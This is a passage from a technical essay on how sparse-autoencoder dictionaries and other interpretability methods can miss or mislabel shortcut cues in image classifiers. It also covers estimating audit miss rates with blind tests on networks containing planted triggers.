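The number of entries that can be active at once also affects mixing. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from five perpendicular features, with two active on average. One feature tended to appear with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of two active entries learned all five correctly.

The researchers then lowered the average to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary. The entries for the other four features each took on some of the feature they tended to appear with. When the researchers reversed the correlation, so that this feature tended to be absent when the others were present, the four entries took on a negative amount of it.

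With a real shortcut, the dictionary entry for "horse" could contain some of the tag, and entries for classes whose images never carry the tag could contain a negative amount of it. Ablating the tag's own entry would then remove only part of the tag's effect.

A low reconstruction error doesn't rule this out. In a larger simulation with 11 of 50 features active on average, an SAE limited to five active entries had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the limit is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum, so training moves away from it.

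Too many active entries can also mix features, but in this simulation many entries stayed correct when 18 were active instead of 11. With five active, every entry was affected. Training that started with too many active entries and then reduced the number still led to the right dictionary, whereas starting with too few left many entries wrong even after the researchers corrected the number.

For a real network, nobody knows the right number of active entries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average overlap between the directions in the dictionary, because mixed entries overlap more. They tested one layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3.2-1B, both language models. The overlap rose sharply when fewer than about 200 entries were active, and detecting concepts from a few entries also worked best around that number. Many public SAEs for language models have fewer than 100 active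 entries. The audits of CLIP and of chest X-rays used 64, but the right number depends on the network, so these results don't show whether 64 was too few.

### Small errors and rare cues

Every SAE leaves part of the activations unexplained, and a shortcut can be in that part. In the earlier example with 100 neurons, ordinary variation has a variance of 4 per neuron, or 400 in total. A watermark of strength 10 on 1% of the pictures adds a variance of about 1 (0.01 × 0.99 × 10²). A dictionary could therefore explain 99% of the variance and leave out the watermark completely, even though the watermark adds 10 to a logit.

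Where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights *w*, the auditor can check how much of it comes from the error:

*w* · *x* = *w* · *b* + Σ *a*ᵢ(*w* · *v*ᵢ) + *w* · *ε*

If the last term is large for some images, the dictionary has missed something that matters for the class, and those images are a good place to look for it. In earlier layers, the auditor would have to run the rest of the network with and without the error to measure its effect. A bigger dictionary won't necessarily recover what is missing. Engels and colleagues, cited by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, found that the error may be nonlinear, in which case it isn't just a sum of further directions.

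Rare cues are likely to end up in the error because they contribute little to the average loss. An entry for a cue of strength 10 that appears on one image in 10,000 reduces the average squared error by 0.01. An entry that reduces the squared error by 0.1 on a fifth of all images reduces the average by 0.02, twice as much.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how many known features SAEs miss. They built artificial activations, each a vector of 100 numbers, by combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions at a time. The SAEs also had 3,200 entries with about 20 active at a time, so their size and sparsity matched the data. In the more realistic version of the test, the most frequent features were active on about 6% of samples and the rarest on about 0.0003%.

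The researchers compared ordinary top-k SAEs with three other designs. BatchTopK limits the number of active entries across a batch, JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each entry, and Matryoshka arranges the entries in nested groups. All four explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k SAE recovered 43% of the features, while the other three each recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent features.

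A tag on 1% of images would be in the most frequent fifth of these features. If each SAE had recovered exactly the most frequent ones, only the top-k SAE of the four would have found the tag.

Rarity can't be the only reason, because those three designs did even worse when all features were equally frequent. In that test, BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 features while explaining about two thirds of the variance, whereas top-k recovered 99.9% of the features. The test was demanding, with 32 times as many features as dimensions, and its features were statistically independent, unlike real ones. The result still shows that an SAE can reproduce activations fairly well with a dictionary that is mostly wrong.

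### Entries that stay inactive when they should respond

An entry's top images show when it is active, but they can't show whether it stayed inactive on other images with the same content. Absorption is one cause of these missed activations. In a medical encoder, an entry for text might respond to captions and labels but not to one hospital's tag, because an entry for that hospital's X-rays has absorbed the tag. If the text entry were ablated, the encoder would still rely on the tag.

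Splitting a cue across several entries can also hide it. If ten entries each cover a tenth of the cue's appearances, each contributes on average a tenth as much to the class score as a single entry would, and all ten may fall below the cut-off for inspection. Chest drains may be such a case, since a language model selected 24 entries for them in the study by Fel and colleagues.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how often entries miss inputs that match their usual content. They used an SAE with about a million entries for the language model Gemma 2 2B. For each entry, they gave another language model 15 texts that activated it, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the entry.

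Of the 1,347 entries that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts seldom explained these failures. When people rated 62 texts that had failed to activate an entry, they judged 79% indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

About 6% of the easily interpreted entries missed at least half of the matching texts. The true share could be higher, because the researchers had to exclude most of the entries they sampled, including those that were rarely active. Entries in larger dictionaries also missed more matching texts on average. If a watermark entry responds to only 20% of watermarked images, an auditor who relies on it would underestimate the number of affected images by a factor of five, and ablating the entry would repair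 only the images it responds to.

An auditor who suspects a cue can run a simple version of this test on images. The auditor pastes the watermark onto many different pictures and measures how often the dictionary entry responds. Repeating this separately for each class would expose absorption.

### A different dictionary from every seed

Whether a shortcut gets its own entry can also depend on the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched the entries of the two dictionaries one to one and counted a match as shared if both the directions and the encoder weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs with about 131,000 entries trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the entries were shared. In SAEs with about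 32,000 entries trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, 42% were shared.

Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of dictionary entries found in just one of them. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an average dictionary's entries still appeared in none of the other eight. These entries were harder to interpret on average, but many had good explanations, so a single run misses features that an auditor could have understood. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than top-k SAEs, and longer training increased the overlap.

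The number of runs an auditor needs depends on how likely the shortcut is to get its own dictionary entry in each run. If that chance is 30%, an auditor who does five runs has an 83% chance of finding the shortcut at least once, compared with 23% if the chance per run is 5%.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, suggest that many dictionary entries are either very stable or very unstable across training runs. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other dictionaries contained a close match for each entry. On average, an entry had a match in about 75% of them, but many entries had one in nearly every dictionary, while a smaller group had one in almost none. This average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because the dictionaries were smaller and only the directions had to match.

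The unstable entries were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and many responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones. But these effects were averaged over ordinary text, and a tag that decides the answer for one image in 500 would also have little effect on an average.

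Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable entries of different runs span much the same subspace. Different seeds seem to divide this subspace differently, so a shortcut's direction might lie in it every time without matching any single entry. Knowing the subspace does little to narrow an auditor's search, because its effective dimension was 59% to 65% of the layer's.

### Can the usual scores recognise a good dictionary?

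Auditors can't count recovered features in a real network, so they rely on indirect measures, such as whether people or language models can describe the entries. To test these measures, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. In one version, the dictionary's directions were fixed. In another, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In a third, the encoder's weights were fixed.

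On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the partly random dictionaries scored almost as well as the fully trained ones.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The trained entries may still be meaningful despite this result. Even at a cosine of 0.8, a direction can have a learned component of 0.6 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The encoder, which determines which inputs activate an entry, is also free to learn in that version, so an entry could detect watermarks well while its direction is mostly random. The auditor would see a convincing set of watermarked images, but ablating the entry would change the activations mainly in an irrelevant direction.

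Good scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the directions the network uses. An auditor searching for shortcuts could apply the same control by checking whether the trained dictionary leads to more confirmed shortcuts than a partly random one.

### How much of this applies to images?

The horse-and-tag arithmetic and Dorrell's conditions apply to any activations, whether from text or images. The percentages for sensitivity, shared entries and random baselines were measured on language models and could be quite different for an image encoder.

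Among image studies, the astronomy audit found that changing only the seed could make a large difference. But Longon and colleagues found matches between separately trained ImageNet networks, which suggests that SAEs for image networks recover at least some reproducible structure. Wesp and colleagues used a random encoder as a control, but this didn't test whether a trained dictionary is any better than a partly random one.

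The amount of training data may be a bigger problem for images. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with reference SAEs trained on 500 million activations from the same language model. With 5 million activations, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but in one SAE for Gemma-2-2B only 2% of the dictionary entries closely matched the reference. With 50 million, 29% did.

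The SAEs in the CLIP audit used one activation per image, and ImageNet has just over a million training images, so they had fewer distinct activations than the smallest sample in the language-model study. The comparison is rough, because a dictionary may need fewer examples of image summaries than of words in context. Still, a low reconstruction error wouldn't show that the dictionary had enough data.

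### Methods for more reliable dictionaries

One response to this variation is to use several dictionaries. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes two ways to do this. Naive bagging trains several SAEs from different starting weights and averages their reconstructions, which amounts to pooling their entries. Boosting trains each new SAE on the error left by the previous ones. On three language models, the paper reports that ensembles had better reconstruction, stability and Spurious Correlation Removal scores than a single SAE of the same total size, though Chanin considers the last of these scores unreliable.

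Boosting seems particularly suitable for rare shortcuts. In the 100-neuron example, the watermark accounts for about 0.25% of the variance. If the first SAE removes 90% of the other variation but misses the watermark, the watermark's share of the remaining variance rises to about 2.4%, so the second SAE should be more likely to learn an entry for it.

Neither method helps much with merged entries. If the tag never appears without a horse, every SAE in the ensemble is subject to the same trade-off and can merge the two. Pooling five dictionaries of 30,000 entries also leaves 150,000 entries to label.

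Gerasimov and colleagues reduce the pool by removing near-duplicates and keeping the entries that reappear most often across seeds. After brief further training, the dictionaries were more stable than ordinary ones and explained almost as much variance. This method suits someone who wants a reproducible description of the network, but it has a serious drawback for an auditor, because a rare shortcut that had an entry in only two of 50 runs would be among the first removed.

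*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) changes the SAE itself. If a picture activates only one entry and the SAE reproduces it exactly, the dot product of that entry's encoder weights and its direction must be 1 (ignoring constant terms). In ordinary SAEs, this product is near 0 for many entries, so *Aligned Training* fixes it at 1 for every entry.

Aligned training improved reconstruction and agreement between seeds on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. It also nearly eliminated dead entries (those that are never active), which made up about 20% of a standard SAE with an L1 penalty and 4,096 entries. Results on Spurious Correlation Removal improved for Pythia but were mixed for Gemma. Aligned training shouldn't be expected to separate the horse from the tag in a merged entry, because a merged entry can satisfy the rule as easily as a pure one.

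Archetypal dictionaries are another attempt to make training runs produce similar dictionaries. Each direction must be a weighted average of representative points in the data, usually cluster centres. The original work reported much better agreement between runs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) examined the method in *Ablating Archetypes*, including on an image encoder. They argue that agreement improved because every run started from the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training began.

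On Pythia-160M, archetypal dictionaries with different starting points grew more similar during training, but more slowly than ordinary top-k dictionaries did. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance between runs was about 0.35 for the archetypal dictionaries and 0.17 for the ordinary ones.

The way researchers measured agreement may also have inflated it. If all activations share a large average component, any two cluster centres point in similar directions, whatever they represent. In the image encoder DINOv2, the average cosine between centres was 0.298, and subtracting the mean reduced it to about zero. The researchers who tested this found no such correction in the original method's public code.

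Without that correction, averaging data points is also a poor way to isolate a shortcut. Any weighted average of horse pictures with and without the tag contains at least as much horse as tag, so no dictionary entry built this way can represent the tag alone. A relaxed version of the method could reduce this problem by letting each entry move a limited distance from the average.

An auditor can also accept that there is no single correct dictionary. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is better seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" than as a complete list of the features a network uses. By that standard, disagreement between seeds doesn't invalidate a discovery. If an auditor finds a watermark entry and then shows that pasting watermarks onto ordinary pictures changes the network's answers, the shortcut is real even if no other run has such an entry.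 Pasting watermarks is also a better way to measure the size of the effect than ablating the entry, because another dictionary may split the same cue among several entries or merge it with a class.

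## What can an audit that finds no shortcut establish?

A single good test can support the claim that a network uses a particular shortcut. For example, an auditor can paste a watermark onto ordinary pictures and check whether the network's answers change. The claim that a network has no shortcut is harder to support, because an audit that finds nothing may have missed one. How much such an audit establishes depends on how often it misses shortcuts that are there.

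A test can be good at supporting the first claim and poor at supporting the second. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use the fact that a vision transformer can process a picture with some of its patches missing. They remove each of the 196 patches in turn, record how far the network's confidence in the right class falls, and compare the patches inside a box around the object with those outside it:

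ratio = largest fall from a patch outside the box ÷ largest fall from a patch inside the box

Suppose removing a patch with a watermark lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.50, and removing any patch of the object lowers it by at most 0.10. The ratio is then at least 4, which is good evidence that this answer depends on the watermark. A low ratio is much weaker evidence that the answer doesn't depend on one. If the watermark covers four patches and any three are enough for the network, removing one doesn't change the confidence. The ratio also can't reveal a cue inside the box, such as a logo on the object.

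### Estimating the miss rate

Researchers can estimate how often an audit misses shortcuts by planting some and asking other people to look for them. One team trains 20 networks, each on data in which a different cue accompanies one class, and checks that each network relies on its cue. It mixes these with networks that have no planted cue. A second team audits them all without knowing the cues or which networks have one, and submits its final answers before the first team reveals the correct ones.

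Suppose the auditors find all 20 planted shortcuts. If their true miss rate is *m*, the probability of a perfect score is (1 − *m*)²⁰. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So a perfect score on 20 shortcuts is still compatible with missing about one in seven. Lower bounds require many more trials.

| Planted shortcuts, all found | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
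|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the auditors find only 19 of the 20 planted shortcuts, the bound rises to about 22%. The calculation also assumes the 20 trials are independent, but 20 watermarks that differ only in colour would be closer to one trial than to 20. Most importantly, the bound applies only to shortcuts like the planted ones, so 20 successes with watermarks give no bound on how often the auditors would miss a shortcut based on skin colour or image brightness.

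The probability that a network with a clean audit has a shortcut depends on how common shortcuts are, as well as on the miss rate. Suppose 100 of 200 networks have one shortcut each, and the auditors miss 14% of them and never raise a false alarm. They clear 14 networks with a shortcut and 100 without, so about 12% of the cleared networks have one. Auditors are less likely to find every shortcut in a network that has many. If a network has ten and they miss each with a probability of 14%, independently, they find all ten only about 22% of the time.

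### When the auditor doesn't know the cue

Adebayo and colleagues ran an early controlled test of this kind, planting hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds as cues. For comparison, they used normal models, in which adding any of these cues moved fewer than 10% of other images into any class. They tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, concept activation vectors, and rankings of the training images that most influenced an answer.

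To imitate an auditor who doesn't know the cue, the researchers used images without it to explain both a model that relied on the cue and a normal model. If the two explanations look alike, nothing in them would alert the auditor. For hand X-rays, where the cue was a tag, three of the four heatmap methods gave a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 (the maximum is 1), and the fourth gave 0.75. The researchers conclude that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag. But by their rule of thumb, scores between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so three methods did give noticeably different heatmaps for the two models. This probably wouldn't help a real auditor, who has no normal model for comparison. Two normal models might also differ about as much from each other.

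In the concept tests, the team tested six parts of the hand and wrist that radiologists inspect to judge bone age. The scores didn't differ significantly between models that relied on a shortcut and normal models, so an auditor who tested only these concepts would have had no reason to suspect the tag. Testing for the tag exposed it, but testing for the blur failed even though the researchers knew it was there. Rankings of training images could expose the tag only if the auditor happened to start from an image that had one.

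Their study with 200 people also shows why a blind test should include normal models. All three kinds of explanation lowered the ratings of the reliant model, even among participants without a warning. But with the rankings of training images, these participants rated the normal model just as low, so this explanation seems to have made them more doubtful in general. With heatmaps or concept tests, they rated the normal model one point higher than the reliant one. This suggests that those explanations helped a little, though participants could doubt a model without having found its shortcut.

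### Blind tests with neurons

Adebayo and colleagues didn't test neuron audits, but Casper, Li and colleagues came close in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted 12 triggers in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet by altering or relabelling a small share of the training images. For example, they relabelled pictures of forks as "cicada", so the network learned to associate forks with cicadas. Four triggers were objects such as forks, four were pasted patches, and four were styles such as an elephant-skin texture over the whole picture.

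For each method, 100 people looked at ten images that the method had generated and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Two of the nine methods visualised inner neurons. For these, the researchers doubled each neuron's activation in the last layer before the class scores, kept the ten neurons whose doubling raised the target class's score most, and generated an image for each.

These images helped people less than visualisations of the class score did. Casper and colleagues suggest two reasons: the network probably recognises a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, and many of the ten neurons may have nothing to do with it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also left out the photographs that most strongly activate each neuron, so it doesn't give a miss rate for a full neuron audit.

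*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that no method helped people identify the styles, and that even the best method led to the right answer only 49% of the time. Some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random among the eight options, only about 42% recognised it.

The competition also included four secret triggers in the same network, all natural objects (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), which entrants had to name without a list of options. Across five entries, 15 of the 20 guesses were right, and two entries got all four. For a single method, a perfect score on four triggers gives an upper bound of 53% on the miss rate, and even that is too low if the method is chosen afterwards as the best of five. Entrants also knew the target classes, which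 narrowed their search.

Both winning entries compared the altered network with a clean one. One, TextCAVs, turns words into directions in the network's activations, then looks for words to which the altered network is much more sensitive than an ordinary ImageNet network. This comparison works well for planted triggers, but there may be no clean network to compare with when a shortcut comes from the data, since another network trained on the same photographs would probably also associate feeders with hummingbirds.

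None of the entries examined inner neurons one by one or used a sparse autoencoder, and there seems to be no comparable blind test of dictionary features in image networks. The closest experiments, by Marks and colleagues on gender and by Fel and colleagues on chest drains, used knowledge of the shortcut at some stage, as did the automatic test that Gadgil and colleagues used to score their ensembles. So there is no measured miss rate for an audit with dictionary features to compare with a miss rate for neurons.

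### Why planted shortcuts may be too easy

Researchers tend to plant cues that they can easily describe, and they need the network to rely on them clearly, so a sharp-edged watermark on every picture of a class is ideal. A natural cue may be on only some of the pictures and look like ordinary background. A dictionary may also merge it with the class. Casper and colleagues warn that planting a trigger tends to create a strong association, so finding it may be much easier than finding a real fault. Their pasted patches changed the network's answer to the target class in 92% to 98% of cases.

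Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, also found that detection depends on how obvious the fault is. They tested whether visualisation methods give different results for normal networks and for networks with deliberate faults. The methods could detect starkly abnormal networks but struggled with subtler faults, and they often failed to identify the images that caused the abnormal behaviour, such as those with a spurious cue.

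In one respect, a planted trigger can be harder to find than a natural shortcut like the photographer's tag, which is usually somewhere in the auditor's own data. Casper and colleagues altered only about one training image in 3,000 for each patch, and an auditor with a clean test set would have no image that shows the trigger.

A useful blind test would therefore include both weak and strong cues and report a separate miss rate for each. In Casper and colleagues' benchmark, an average over all 12 triggers would hide the most important result. The 2023 and 2024 methods together helped people find every patch and object trigger, but the style triggers remained hard to find.

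### Cues that people can't see

People can't see some cues, however carefully they look. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image software leave in a picture's pixels, for example through JPEG compression. These traces can help predict what a picture shows, because people photograph and process different subjects differently. In a large web collection, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

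To test whether networks use such traces, the researchers defined 22 combinations of JPEG settings and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet class. They varied the share of images compressed with their class's setting, compressed the rest with random settings, and trained a ResNet50 on each version of the dataset. As the share grew, a simple classifier could predict the JPEG setting more easily from the network's representation, and the setting interfered more with recognising objects. When class and setting were strongly correlated, accuracy rose on test images with the same pairing but fell on ordinary ones, a Clever Hans effect that no one could detect by looking at the pictures.

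Natural correlations between class and JPEG settings are much weaker, at 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even so, a network trained on the original ImageNet encoded the settings better than one trained on data without the correlation, and networks trained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive to them. Small differences in training methods could explain some of this greater sensitivity, but the experiment with planted correlations makes the shortcut explanation plausible.

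Replacing neurons with dictionary features doesn't solve this problem, because a feature that responds to only one property can still be mislabeled. Suppose a sparse autoencoder had a feature that responded only to low JPEG quality. The images that activated it most might show football matches, or a mixture of subjects with no visible link. An auditor would label the feature "football" or give up on it, and a vision-language model choosing from a list of object names would do no better.

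Instead, the auditor can compare each unit's activation with the information stored in the image files, or save the same pictures with different compression settings and check whether the network's answers change. Neither test requires anyone to see the cue, but someone has to suspect compression. Networks trained with the JPEG correlation also encoded resizing and the make of camera more strongly, so a test for one kind of trace may give some warning of others.

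### Cues that stand out too much

Visible cues cause the opposite problem when an explanation highlights them simply because they stand out. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with 4,800 pictures each of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark was on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In a second, it was on half of each, and in a third it was absent. Networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUROC for telling dogs from cats fell from 0.92 on similar test data to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both.

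The researchers then applied five heatmap methods to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture, ignoring whether each pixel counted for or against a class. The ratio was around 2 with the watermark and around 1 without it, regardless of the network's training data. The heatmaps assigned the watermark more importance for networks trained without watermarks than for the others.

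The presence of a watermark in the picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or equally common in both classes during training explained only 2% to 3%. The heatmaps thus gave almost no indication of which networks had learned the shortcut. Casper and colleagues had similarly found that most of the 16 heatmap methods they tested on pictures with a planted patch struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

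Clark and colleagues used two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, with the same settings that Lapuschkin and colleagues used to study the horse pictures. Clark and colleagues' result means that a bright tag in a heatmap is weak evidence of a shortcut. It doesn't undermine the conclusion about the horse classifier, because Lapuschkin and colleagues also confirmed that conclusion by editing the pictures.

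The experiment examined heatmaps of whole networks, not of neurons or dictionary features. But many audits use heatmaps to decide which part of a top-activating image a unit responds to. If these heatmaps also tend to highlight sharp edges and bright areas, an auditor could label a unit "watermark" when it responds to something less conspicuous in the same pictures. The auditor could catch this mistake by pasting the watermark onto other pictures and measuring the unit's response.

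### False alarms and the number of features

An audit can also raise false alarms because it tests so many features. Suppose an auditor tests 30,000 dictionary features for a link with a class, and counts a link as significant if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. Even if no feature had a real link, about 1,500 would count as significant.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that have no real link with the label. The method creates an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but they contain no additional information about the label. A classifier then learns to predict the label from the originals and copies together,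 and each feature *j* gets the score

*W*ⱼ = |weight of feature *j*| − |weight of its copy|

A feature without a real link is equally likely to score above or below zero. The number of features with strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are there by chance. At a threshold *t*, the estimated false share is

(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) ÷ (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*)

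Enkhbayar applied this to film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and a sparse autoencoder for the language model Pythia-70M. He used the lowest threshold that kept the estimated share of false selections at or below 10%, which selected 129 of the 512 features he tested. On average over many such selections, at most 10% of the selected features should be false. That would be about 13 of the 129, but any one selection could contain more. This guarantee requires the copies to match the real features' distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which is a rough approximation for features that are often exactly zero.

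The method limits false discoveries but not misses, so it doesn't establish the paper's further conclusion that the other 75% of the tested features carry no signal relevant to the task. A relevant feature can fail to reach the threshold because its effect is weak or because another feature carries the same information. Enkhbayar also tested only 512 of the dictionary's 32,768 features, those with the highest average activation, so a rare shortcut would probably have been among the 98% he left out.

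A true discovery also isn't necessarily a shortcut. In a horse classifier, features for manes and for the photographer's tag would both have a real link with the label, so the procedure should select them both. The procedure tests association with the label and doesn't show that the network uses either feature, so the auditor still has to judge which links are illegitimate and test them by changing the pictures. A stricter threshold leaves fewer features to check this way but raises the risk of discarding a real shortcut. A miss rate measured in a blind test therefore applies only to audits that use the same threshold.
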